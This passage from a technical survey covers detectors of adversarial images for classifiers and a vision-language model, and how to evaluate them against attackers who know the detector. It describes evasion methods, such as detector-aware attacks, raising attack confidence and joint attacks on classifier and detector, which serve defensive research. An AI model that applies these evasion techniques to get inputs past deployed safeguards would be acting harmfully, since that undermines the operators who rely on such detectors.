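Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the method on three image datasets and three changes of architecture, with five amounts of training data and four detector-aware attacks. Overall, it had a higher AUROC than a detector trained from scratch on the new network. With very little data, however, training from scratch remained competitive. This weakens the case for the method, since a shortage of attacked and labelled images is a main reason to reuse an old detector. The correction also relies on the old network's vectors, so each new input apparently must pass through both networks.

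### Density and uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues assume that adversarial examples lie away from the region that real images occupy. To detect these examples, they use activations from the last hidden layer and the network's uncertainty.

Their density score measures how close an image is to the training images of its predicted class:

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here φ gives the activations of the last hidden layer, the sum covers all training images xᵢ of the predicted class, and σ controls how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. Suppose σ is 1 and the class has three training images. If they lie at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1 from a new image, its density is 0.78 + 0.37 + 0.37 = 1.52. If they lie at distances of 2, 2.5 and 3 from another image, its density is only 0.02, so that image is more suspicious.

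To measure uncertainty, Feinman and colleagues compute the variance of the outputs over 50 runs with Monte Carlo dropout. If a class has a probability of 0.9 in every run, its variance is 0. If the probability is 0.9 in half the runs and 0.3 in the other half, the variance is 0.09.

The results for fixed attacks on CIFAR-10 show that the two scores cover different cases. The basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps, appears twice, once stopped as soon as the prediction changed and once continued well beyond that point. The third and fourth columns compare each attacked image with its original.

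| Attack | Average ℓ2 change | Uncertainty rose | Density fell | AUROC of both scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, stopped at the boundary | 0.48 | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.811 |
| BIM, continued | 2.14 | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.954 |
| FGSM | 2.74 | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.722 |
| Carlini–Wagner (few pixels) | 2.70 | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.922 |

When BIM kept altering images after they were misclassified, uncertainty rose for only 4% of them, so a detector that used uncertainty alone would have rated nearly all of them at least as safe as their originals. Density still fell for almost all of them, so the combined score did well. It did less well on MNIST, where this attack was the hardest to detect of the five that Feinman and colleagues tried, with an AUROC of 0.821.

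The combined AUROC over all the fixed attacks was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN. The negatives included images with random noise as large as the adversarial changes.

The density score needs only clean images, but combining it with uncertainty requires a logistic regression trained on attacked images too. Each new input requires 50 passes through the network and a comparison with every training image of its predicted class (5,000 on CIFAR-10). The detector is likely to wrongly flag clean images that are ambiguous or look unlike the rest of their class. Many of the ambiguous images will be misclassified, so a flag may indicate an ordinary classification error instead of an attack.

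### Simplifying the input

Feature squeezing classifies an image and one or more simplified copies of it, then flags the image if the predictions differ too much. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's examples of simplification are reducing the number of brightness levels and smoothing the image. The assumption is that simplification removes the fine detail an adversarial prediction depends on without changing correct predictions.

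Reducing the number of brightness levels doesn't always remove an attack. On a scale from 0 to 255, 16 evenly spaced levels are 17 steps apart. If an attack raises a pixel value from 100 to 108, both values round to 102 and the change disappears. If it raises a value from 105 to 113, they round to 102 and 119, so the change more than doubles. An increase of eight steps disappears for nine out of every 17 starting values and grows for the other eight. The method works better on images of handwritten digits, since most of their pixels are nearly black or white. Rounding these to two levels erases most changes smaller than half the brightness range.

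This may partly explain why feature squeezing missed most of the CIFAR-10 images altered by a fixed FGSM attack in the comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues.

The method is easy to add to an existing classifier because it needs no training beyond setting a threshold on clean images. Each simplified copy requires one more pass through the classifier. The method tends to flag clean images whose class depends on fine detail, such as fur or small print, and images so close to the decision boundary that almost any change can alter the predicted class.

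### Closeness to the boundary

Many attacks look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so they leave the image just across the decision boundary. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses this closeness to the boundary to detect attacked images. The paper first checks the idea with CLEVER, the sampling-based estimate of the input margin. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, the average CLEVER score was 0.385 when clean, 0.033 after BIM and 0.0005 after a Carlini–Wagner attack. It was still 0.274 after FGSM, whose single step may land well past the boundary.

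CLEVER took up to 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a much faster measure, the number of steps that an attack needs to change the prediction. The version based on BIM works as follows:

1. Run BIM on 1,000 clean images and count the steps until each prediction changes.
2. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation s of these counts, after a transformation if they don't follow a bell curve.
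3. Run BIM on the new input and compute z = (count − μ)/s.
4. Flag the input if z is below −1.28, a threshold that about 10% of clean images also fall below.

This version needs no attacked images. The table shows results averaged over several fixed attacks per dataset. Zhao and colleagues chose the MNIST and CIFAR-10 thresholds to match the false alarm rate of an earlier detector. The second and third columns give the average number of queries to the network per input.

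| Dataset | Queries, attacked | Queries, clean | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 148 | 99.8% | up to 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14 | 65 | 93.0% | up to 26.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 4 | 95.2% | 10.4% |

Clean inputs take the most work, and most inputs in practice are clean. Zhao and colleagues point out that a detector could stop the search once the count reaches the threshold, since it would accept the input anyway. This would cap the search at about 35 queries for CIFAR-10.

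### Vulnerable images and confident attacks

BIM moves the image by a fixed amount at each step, so the step count is roughly proportional to the input margin. The input margin also defines vulnerability, so a detector based on it can't tell a clean image near the boundary from one that an attacker has put there. The one-dimensional classifier from the earlier example has its boundary at 0. With steps of 0.01 and an attack budget of 0.1, the counts are:

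| Input | x | Steps to change the prediction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 51 | clean, correct and robust |
| B | 0.04 | 5 | clean, correct but vulnerable |
| C | −0.03 | 4 | clean but misclassified |
| E | −0.03 | 4 | adversarial, made by moving B by −0.07 |
| F | −0.06 | 7 | adversarial, made by moving B by −0.10 |

Any threshold that catches E also flags C. F is a more confident adversarial example, because the attacker used the whole budget to move past the boundary. F needs more steps than B, so any threshold that catches F also flags both B and C.

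If the detector could measure the margin perfectly, a threshold of ε would catch every attack that changed the prediction, since undoing the attack restores the original prediction. But it would also flag every clean vulnerable image. At ε = 8/255, that is roughly a third of the test images for the adversarially trained network PA20 and nearly all of them for the ordinary network. Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but lets an attacker evade detection by moving the image further into the wrong class.

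The results on two CIFAR-10 classifiers fit this explanation. The BIM detector had an AUROC of only 0.712 for fixed FGSM attacks on a weak classifier with 80.3% accuracy, compared with 0.899 on a more accurate one. Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor result to the weak classifier's clean images, because they are nearly as easy to attack as the adversarial ones.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how confidence affects the step count. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a parameter κ that sets how far the wrong class must lead before the attack stops. Raising κ from 0 to 8 on CIFAR-10 increased the average number of steps needed to change the prediction again from 1.4 to 34. It also increased the ℓ2 size of the adversarial change from 0.41 to 0.99, so they propose pairing the detector with one that looks for large alterations. When they raised κ to try to evade the detector on MNIST, only about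 3% of the adversarial examples escaped even at κ = 20, but raising confidence is only one way to evade a detector.

### Response to random noise

*NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) is also based on the idea that adversarial examples are less stable than clean images, but it uses random noise instead of an attack. The neuron coverage change rate (NCCR) measures how much the outputs of selected neurons change when noise is added to the image. As a single number, its values for clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images overlapped, so Pu and colleagues feed a vector of changes into a three-layer network with 1,792 parameters, which they train on clean and attacked images.

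Adding random noise to an image gives little information about its distance to the nearest boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so noise typically moves it toward or away from the boundary by only about 1/55 of the noise's ℓ2 size. NCCR is better understood as a measure of how strongly the activations respond to ordinary small changes. Since it uses a trained network to interpret this measure, it also has much in common with the detector by Metzen and colleagues.

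This shows in how well it handles different attacks. On one CIFAR-10 network, Pu and colleagues compared NCCR, trained on FGSM images, with the best results for Attack as Defense. The comparison used only fixed attacks.

| Attack | AUROC of NCCR | AUROC of Attack as Defense |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.997 | 0.900 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.999 | 0.918 |
| JSMA | 0.893 | 0.989 |

JSMA makes large changes to a few pixels, whereas the noise in NCCR affects the whole image. Training on JSMA images raised NCCR's AUROC for that attack to 0.942. NCCR also worked for speaker recognition, with an AUROC between 0.943 and 0.997 against fixed attacks.

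Each input needs at least one extra pass with noise. Pu and colleagues claim that this takes little computation, but they leave a comparison of running times to future work. Clean images that respond strongly to noise are the most likely false alarms. An operator whose cameras already produce noisy images should test for these false alarms in particular.

### Judging a batch

Traces of adversarial alteration that are too faint to identify in one image may become clear across many. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two statistics to test whether a batch of recent inputs differs from a reference set of clean ones.

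The first, variance discrepancy (VD), compares the spread of the two sets' features. Zhou and colleagues use a similarity measure that is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart, so the spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between its images. If three clean images have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their spread is 0.2. If three new images have similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, their spread is 0.6. VD is the squared difference between the two spreads, 0.16.

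The second, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures local stability. It adds random noise to each image several times, records how much and in which directions the features vary, and compares these patterns between the two sets.

USAD puts VD and PCD in a vector s and computes sᵀΣ⁻¹s, where Σ is their covariance matrix across random batches of clean images. This gives less weight to a statistic that varies a lot on clean data. To set the threshold, the method pools the batch with the reference set, repeatedly splits the pool at random, and recomputes sᵀΣ⁻¹s for each split. It flags the batch if the original value exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones. A clean batch from the same source as the reference set then has at most a 5% chance of being flagged.

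The next table shows how often each statistic flagged CIFAR-10 batches at ε = 4/255. The fixed attack is PGD, and the detector-aware attack targets the statistic being tested.

| Batch | Attack | VD | PCD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 adversarial | fixed | 100% | 48.6% | 100% |
| 10 adversarial | detector-aware | 18.6% | 38.8% | 81.8% |
| 20 adversarial, 30 clean | fixed | 99.8% | 14.2% | 90.0% |
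| 10 adversarial, 40 clean | fixed | 77.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| 50 clean | none | 6.0% | 5.6% | 3.8% |

Combining the statistics makes the test much harder to evade but less sensitive when most of the batch is clean. VD alone is better at detecting a fixed attack in a mixed batch, but an attacker who knows about it can evade it most of the time. USAD flagged every batch that contained 50 adversarial images, even when the attacker knew about the detector.

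Adversarial inputs don't usually fill a batch, however. If 100 inputs in a million are adversarial and arrive at random, only about one in 200 batches of 50 contains one. A 5% false alarm rate would also produce about 1,000 false alarms across the 20,000 batches. The method is better suited to detecting a burst of attacks, after which another detector or a person has to find the altered inputs. It responds to any difference between the two sets, so a new camera or a change of season might trigger it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can do this.

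### Vision-language models

Vision-language models pose a further problem, because many of them describe an image in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector for such models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once, and then reconstructs the original activations from those features. SAEgis uses one in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with about three billion parameters:

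1. Place the autoencoder where the model converts image information into input for its language part, and train it to reconstruct the activations on 500,000 samples. It has 32,768 features, of which 64 are active at a time.
2. Run a set of clean and attacked images through the model. Score each feature on each image by multiplying its highest activation by log(1 + n), where n is the number of image tokens (the pieces into which the model divides the image) that activate it.
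3. Keep the 256 features whose average score rises most under attack.
4. For a new image, count how many of these features are active per token on average.
5. Flag the image if this count exceeds the 98th percentile of the counts for clean images.

The threshold is meant to limit false alarms to 2%, but it is based on only 100 clean images, so about two of them determine its value. The actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 7% on similar images, and it could be higher on other kinds of images.

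All the reported tests used fixed attacks. When the test images came from a different dataset than the one used to choose the features, such as medical images instead of everyday photographs, a version of SAEgis that combines three layers kept precision and recall above 90% in most cases. The precision of a simpler detector, which compares the model's activations with the averages for clean and attacked images, fell to about 70%. SAEgis with only the layer described above did much worse when the attack changed, though an autoencoder in the first vision layer still performed well. An operator can't know in advance which layer a new attack will affect, which is a good reason to combine several.

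Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, apply the older idea of distance from clean data to models such as CLIP. They observe that the vectors these models produce spread mainly along a few directions, and show under certain assumptions that an attack increases the expected distance from an image's vector to that of a random clean image. Their detector compares each new vector with a batch of clean ones, using one of four scores:

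- the average distance to the k nearest clean vectors
- the density of clean vectors nearby
- the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the clean average relative to how much the clean vectors vary in each direction
- local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which depends on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

LID is −1 divided by the average of log(r/r_max) over the k nearest neighbours, where r is a neighbour's distance and r_max is the largest of these distances. Neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a LID of 1.4. Neighbours at 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give a LID of 16, because the image has no close neighbours but several at nearly the same distance.

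LID uses several layers and requires a logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images. The other scores need clean reference vectors and a threshold. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report consistently high AUROCs, and their tests include detector-aware attacks. Their assumption doesn't hold for every measure of unfamiliarity, though. In the SAEgis experiments, the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which should be larger for unfamiliar activations, was almost the same for clean and attacked images.

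### Requirements and typical false alarms

The last column is partly inferred from how each detector works, because most of the studies report how many clean inputs a detector flags but not which ones.

| Detector | Signal | Training needs | Work per input | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network on activations | Learned pattern in one layer | An attacked copy of every training image | One pass and a small network | Unknown for noisy images; depends on the training data |
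| GraphRectify | Learned relations between layers | An old detector, and attacked images for the new network | Apparently a pass through both networks | Similar to the network on activations |
| Density and uncertainty | Distance from the predicted class, and varying outputs | Clean images, and attacked ones to combine the scores | 50 passes and a comparison with the training images | Unusual, ambiguous or misclassified images |
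| Feature squeezing | Answer changes after simplification | A threshold set on clean images | One extra pass per simplified copy | Images that depend on fine detail or lie near the boundary |
| Attack as Defense (BIM) | Few attack steps needed to change the answer | 1,000 clean images | From a few queries to more than 100 | Vulnerable images, including many misclassified ones |
| NCCR | Activations change under noise | Clean and attacked images | At least one extra pass and a small network | Images that are sensitive to noise |
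| USAD | Batch differs in spread and stability | A clean reference set | Several noisy passes, and a test for each batch | Any harmless change in the source of the images |
| SAEgis | Features linked to attacks are active | A sparse autoencoder and some attacked images | One pass and one or more autoencoders | Clean images from a different source |
| GeoDetect | Distance from clean vectors | Clean images, and attacked ones for LID | One pass and a comparison with a clean batch | Unusual images |

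## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from fixed attacks, which ignore the detector. Even if the detector flags the one image that such an attack returns, it may miss other misclassified points in the ε-ball. For example, a detector that flags only inputs close to the boundary can catch every attack that stops just past the boundary and still miss an input moved further into the wrong class, such as F in the one-dimensional example.

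Random testing can also miss rare failures that an attacker would deliberately search for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that an attacker who knew about the detector could evade each of ten published detectors. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to an attacker unaware of the detector a bare minimum, and they ask researchers not to cite the 2017 study to justify testing only against such an attacker.

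Fixed and detector-aware attacks can give opposite results. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, trained networks of six architectures to detect attacked images from three datasets. Every detector had an AUROC of 1.00 against fixed PGD attacks. Against attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector, the average AUROC was between 0.00 and 0.13, depending on the dataset. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means the detectors usually rated attacked images as cleaner than clean ones.

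### The evaluator's procedure

1. State the threat model: what the attacker wants, knows and may change, including the norm and ε.
2. Set the detector's threshold so that it flags a chosen share of clean inputs, such as 5%, and keep it there.
3. Attack the classifier and the detector together. Count a success only when the classifier errs and the detector doesn't flag the same input.
4. Check that the attack search finds adversarial examples where they are known to exist.
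5. Report robust accuracy with detection, together with the false positive rate.

The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the detector works. Cryptographers make the same assumption and keep only the key secret. Carlini and colleagues allow a detector to have secrets if the operator can easily replace them and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. Random noise drawn afresh for each input meets this standard, but a fixed random vector added to the outputs doesn't, because an attacker can find it by comparing actual outputs with expected ones. The threat model also limits which attacks count. If a designer claims protection only against changes up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, evading the detector with a larger change doesn't refute the claim.

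Fixing the false positive rate matters because a detector that flagged everything would stop every attack. Such a detector would score zero on robust accuracy with detection, which counts an image only if the system accepts the clean version and classifies it correctly. Suppose a classifier gets 92 of 100 clean images right, the detector wrongly flags four of those 92, and the attacks find an unflagged error within ε of 60 of the remaining 88. Robust accuracy with detection is then 28%, and a better attack could only lower it.

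As with AutoAttack, an image counts as broken if any one of several attacks succeeds on it. If one attack breaks half of the images and another breaks the other half, robust accuracy is 0%, although measuring it against either attack alone would give 50%.

### Checking the attack

A failed attack may mean that the detector is strong or that the search is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, distinguish the two by planting adversarial examples for the attack to find. For each clean image, the test works as follows:

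1. Make some copies with small random changes and others with changes of the full size ε.
2. Keep all of the classifier's layers except the last. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups of copies, and skip the image if it can't do so perfectly.
3. Run the original attack on this modified classifier. Every copy at distance ε is now an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none is too weak.
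4. Run a random search with about as many tries. If it often succeeds, the test was too easy.

With a detector, the evaluator plants only copies that the detector accepts, so an unflagged adversarial example exists. But if the detector rarely flags anything in this artificial task, an attack that ignores it could still pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the detector flags the planted copies and the attack must find an input that both changes the prediction and triggers the detector. An adequate attack must pass both tests.

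Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11 defences concerned with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Failing the test means that the original evaluation gave no good reason to think the defence strong, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak.

Readers can also find warning signs in a paper's published results. Most of those below come from the checklist by Carlini and colleagues.

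| Warning sign | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Attack success doesn't rise with ε | A larger ball contains every point of a smaller one |
| Some images survive even an enormous budget | With no limit on the change, an attacker could substitute a clean image of another class |
| A fixed attack does better than a detector-aware one | An informed attacker could have used the fixed attack |
| Random noise or a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient-based one | The gradient may be giving the search no useful direction |
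| Doubling the number of steps raises success | The search stopped too early |
| The test uses only the training attack or close relatives of it | The detector may have adapted to one way of searching |

The first sign applies to informed attackers. A fixed attack that always uses its whole budget ε can become easier to detect as ε grows, as FGSM did against MagNet. An informed attacker may use less than the full budget, so a larger budget can't make the attack harder.

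Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their checklist as a pass mark, because some completely ineffective defences would probably satisfy all of it.

### A Few Large Shifts: how the detector works

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) tested one detector against both fixed attacks and attacks designed with knowledge of the detector. The detector is based on the hypothesis that an attack's effect on the activations grows abruptly at a few places in the network. To measure this growth, they calculate the mean squared difference between the activations for the clean and altered images at each layer. If this difference is 0.010, 0.012, 0.015 and 0.300 at four successive layers, it grows by factors of 1.2, 1.25 and 20, and the largest factor is 89% of their sum.

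They tested the hypothesis on 12 combinations of dataset and network, using cropping, flipping and random noise to establish a normal range for each factor. At least one factor exceeded its range for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. For attacked images, the largest factor averaged 70% of the sum.

A deployed detector doesn't have the clean original, so Yun and colleagues use two indirect scores, both fitted on clean images only. For the first, Recovery Testing (RT), they train small networks to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer before the logits. The score is

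RT = (log n − H) · log ē

where n is the number of reconstructed layers, ē is the average squared error, and H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax. The first factor is 0 when all layers have the same error, and it grows as the error becomes concentrated in a few layers. Four errors of 2 give a score of 0. Errors of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 6 have a slightly lower average but give a score of 0.82.

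The second score, Logit-layer Testing (LT), uses up to six learned transformations of the image. On clean images, these alter the activations but hardly change the prediction. LT is high when the prediction changes a lot relative to the activations, especially if the original output was uncertain.

Yun and colleagues combine the scores by converting each to a number of standard deviations from the typical clean image, then adding the squares. An image at the 98th percentile for RT and the 50th for LT has a combined score of about 4.2. An image at the 2nd percentile for RT with the same LT has the same combined score, so unusually low values also count as suspicious.

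They set the threshold using clean images held out from fitting the scores. For n such images and a target false-positive rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 images and a target of 5%, k is 95. A new clean image is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, and it is flagged only if it ranks in the top five.

After calibration on 5,000 images, the detector flagged 5.6% of 5,000 others, close to the target. The guarantee fails when the inputs change. At the same threshold, the detector flagged 79% of pixelated images and 35% of images with random noise. Recalibrating on similarly altered images brought both rates back to about 5%, but Yun and colleagues don't report how many attacks the detector still catches at the new thresholds.

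### A Few Large Shifts: results under attack

The next table gives results for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and false positive rates of 5% and 50%. Each percentage is the share of attacked images that the system either classified correctly or flagged.

| Attack | Aimed at the detector? | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | no | 99.3% | 99.95% |
| AutoAttack | no | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| SimBA (no gradients) | no | 97.6% | 97.9% |
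| Orthogonal-PGD | yes | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| PGD on classifier and detector together | yes | 20.7% | 68.5% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, the same detector stops 99% of attacks in one test and 21% in another. The last row shows that the first detector-aware attack wasn't a strong enough test, since the second one succeeded more often.

The percentages in the last row leave out images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, and they count a flagged attack as stopped even if the detector would also have flagged the clean image. The classifier gets 92.5% of clean images right, but at the 5% setting the detector flags some of these, about 4% of all clean images. With both corrections, robust accuracy with detection at this setting is between 15% and 19%. PA20 has a robust accuracy of 61% at the same budget without any detector. The table shows much better results at the 50% setting,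 but the system then accepts and correctly classifies only 48.7% of clean images.

Even these figures may be too high. Yun and colleagues tried their strongest attack with three values of one setting. At the 5% threshold, the highest value did the most damage, so a higher one might have done more. They acknowledge that stronger detector-aware searches, repeated restarts and query-based attacks remain to be tried. SimBA is query-based, but it queries only the classifier, so it can't show whether misleading gradients in the detector are protecting the system.

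The fixed-attack results are also inconsistent. Yun and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.9999 against AutoAttack on this network, but in the table above, the detector misses 11% of AutoAttack images at a false positive rate of 5% and 6% at a false positive rate of 50%. Given these miss rates and the ones they report at 10% and 25%, the AUROC can be at most about 0.96, so the two results must come from different conditions.

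The detector still compares well with some others. Against the joint attack at a false positive rate of 25%, the system resisted between 44% and 54% of attempts, compared with about 19% for each of two earlier methods. One of these, BEYOND, uses a large external network to compare an image with altered copies of itself. BEYOND did better against Orthogonal-PGD at the smaller budget of 0.01, scoring 88.4% to the system's 75.4% at a false positive rate of 5%.

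### Adding the detector to a robust classifier

Yun and colleagues also paired the detector with three adversarially trained classifiers. The strongest had a robust accuracy of 55.88% alone and 83.08% with the detector, under a detector-aware attack.

The second figure can be estimated by multiplying separate rates only if the detector is equally likely to flag an attacked image whether or not the classifier gets it right. The classifier fails on 44.12% of attacked images, and the detector misses 26.97% of all attacked images. Under that assumption, both would fail on 11.90% of attacked images, so the system would resist 88.10% of attacks. Subtraction shows how far the assumption is from true. The last two columns are derived from the published figures.

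| Classifier alone | Estimate by multiplication | Measured together | Flagged when classifier is wrong | Flagged when classifier is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.84% | 74.03% | 77.44% | 76% | 22% |
| 12.71% | 68.34% | 74.57% | 71% | 15% |
| 55.88% | 88.10% | 83.08% | 62% | 82% |

With the strongest classifier, the detector flagged 82% of the attacked images that the classifier got right, but only 62% of those it got wrong. Many of the flags were therefore redundant, and multiplying the separate rates for the classifier and detector overstated the combined result by five points. One possible reason is that once an attack has changed the prediction, the attacker can concentrate on avoiding the detector. With the two weaker classifiers, the detector flagged a larger share of the errors than of the correct answers, so multiplication understated the result. Because multiplication can err in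 either direction, an evaluator has to measure the classifier and detector together.

Yun and colleagues also don't report a false positive rate for the 83.08% result, so the loss in clean accuracy is unknown. In another test, they report that the detector and an adversarially trained classifier together resisted at least 93% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. They don't give the classifier's robust accuracy without the detector, so the detector's contribution is unclear.

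### Training on attacks aimed at the detector

A natural remedy for detectors that fail against unfamiliar attacks is to include those attacks in training. Metzen and colleagues tried this in 2017 and recovered part of the lost accuracy. Lapid and colleagues report much larger gains with RADAR, which trains the detector and leaves the classifier unchanged. For each batch of images, RADAR runs an attack with a perturbation budget of 16/255, designed to fool both the classifier and the current detector. It then trains the detector on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

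After 20 passes through the data, the average AUROC against detector-aware attacks had risen to 0.98 or 0.99 on every dataset. At a false positive rate of 5%, the average success rate of these attacks fell from between 84% and 99% to 2% or less. Lapid and colleagues say there is no trade-off with clean accuracy, because the classifier stays the same. However, the system still loses a correct answer whenever the detector wrongly flags a correctly classified image.

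Several of the results match the warning signs above. At a false positive rate of 5%, the reported robust accuracy was 99.2% for ε = 0.01 but 99.8% for ε = 8/255. The true figure can't be higher for the larger budget, so the attack must have missed some adversarial examples. Lapid and colleagues find the same trend more widely: attack success generally falls as ε grows. An attacker with a large budget can still make small changes, so success shouldn't fall even if the detectors learned to recognise large changes by training on them.

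On ImageNet, the ResNet-18 detector had an AUROC of 0.95 against fixed PGD and 1.00 against the detector-aware attacks. In a working test, the detector-aware attacks should have been harder to detect. Lapid and colleagues also observed that the attacker's loss levelled off early at a high value. They take this as evidence of resilience, but the loss could also level off this way if the attack's search no longer had a useful direction to follow.

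The tests used only PGD and two closely related detector-aware attacks, one of which was also used to generate the training images. A robust accuracy near 100% is also far above the 73.7% of the best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench, which is hard to believe given Tramèr's theoretical results. RADAR may well have made the detectors harder to evade, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Signature-guided training

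*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports more modest results. Its detector is a second classifier, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the original classifier. The score is 1 minus the probability the verifier gives to the original classifier's prediction. If the original classifier predicts "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set to flag about 5% of clean images.

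The verifier learns to recover the true class of images that an attack has altered to mislead both networks. Training also uses an "activation signature" for each class:

1. Select up to 256 activations that best separate genuine images of the class from adversarial examples aimed at it.
2. Record the typical value and spread of each activation on genuine images.
3. When creating training attacks, favour altered images whose activations resemble the signature of the wrong class.

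Another term in the loss keeps the verifier's outputs on clean images close to the original classifier's. The finished detector runs each network only once and doesn't need the signatures.

The next table shows the results for attacks aimed at both networks. STL-10 consists of photographs in ten classes, mostly animals and vehicles. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget is 3.0.

| Dataset | AUROC, ℓ∞ | Successful attacks accepted, ℓ∞ | AUROC, ℓ2 | Successful attacks accepted, ℓ2 |
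|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 57% | 0.645 | 96% |
| SVHN | 0.808 | 57% | 0.715 | 95% |
| STL-10 | 0.799 | 51% | 0.879 | 38% |

Four simpler detectors, including MSP, accepted 97% to 100% of the ℓ∞ attacks aimed at them. The verifier is therefore clearly better, but it still accepted more than half of the attacks that fooled the classifier.

The improvement comes from training on detector-aware attacks. Without them, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010 in the run that tested this. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made detection slightly worse. A verifier trained without signatures had an AUROC of 0.832 on CIFAR-10 and accepted 51% of attacks.

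The size of the images may explain why the ℓ2 results differ so much. The verifier was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, which can change a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image by at most 1.74 in the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ2 test allowed changes of up to 3.0, well beyond any in training. STL-10 images are normally 96 pixels square, and at that size the same ℓ∞ budget allows an ℓ2 change of up to 5.2, so a budget of 3.0 is less extreme.

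Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested two ℓ∞ attacks that they had not used in training, and the results were within about one percentage point of those for PGD. This is weak evidence of protection against other kinds of attack, because one of the two is a variant of PGD and the other ends with a PGD search. Every attack had to reach a wrong class chosen in advance. An attacker who would accept any wrong class has more options and might evade the verifier more often.

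The verifier is itself an adversarially trained classifier, with 85.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images compared with about 93% for the original. An operator could use it without the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report its accuracy under attack when used this way, so their results don't show whether the pair is more robust than the verifier alone.

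## Certificates: proving that an input cannot be flipped

A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a given distance, measured in a stated norm, alters the classifier's prediction. The proof covers every attack within that distance, including those not yet invented, whereas a failed attack leaves open whether a stronger one would have succeeded.

### What a certificate settles

A certificate at ε proves that an input is not vulnerable at ε. In the one-dimensional example, where ε is 0.1, input A can be certified because it lies 0.50 from the boundary. Inputs B, C, E and F lie within 0.1 of the boundary, so no sound method can certify them.

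A certificate does not show that the prediction is correct. Input D lies 0.40 from the boundary, so it also qualifies for one, but the classifier misclassifies it.

A certified input z cannot be a successful adversarial example made by moving a correctly classified clean input x by at most ε. Such an x would lie in the ε-ball around z, where the prediction is constant, so the classifier would give x and z the same class and the attack would fail. The certificate does not rule out that an attacker started from an input the classifier already got wrong, such as D, or moved x further than ε.

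### Bound propagation

Bound propagation computes a range for each number inside the network that holds for every input in the ε-ball. If the predicted class's logit stays above all the others, the input is robust. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. Suppose a network receives x = 0.5, ε is 0.1, and the network computes

u = ReLU(x − 0.5), v = ReLU(0.5 − x), lead = 0.15 − u − v

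Here the lead is the predicted class's logit minus its only rival's. As x varies from 0.4 to 0.6, u and v each range from 0 to 0.1. Interval bound propagation treats u and v separately, so it guarantees only that the lead is at least 0.15 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.05, which is too low to rule out a change of class. But at every x in this range, u or v is 0, so the lead never falls below 0.05 and the input is robust.

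Linear bound propagation avoids this error by bounding each unit with a straight line in x. On this range, u is at most (x − 0.4)/2 and v is at most (0.6 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so u + v is at most 0.1 and the lead is at least 0.05.

The straight lines also lose precision in deeper networks. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, note that such methods commonly fail more often as network depth and ε increase. These methods are "incomplete", meaning that they may fail to prove that a robust input is robust.

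### Complete verification

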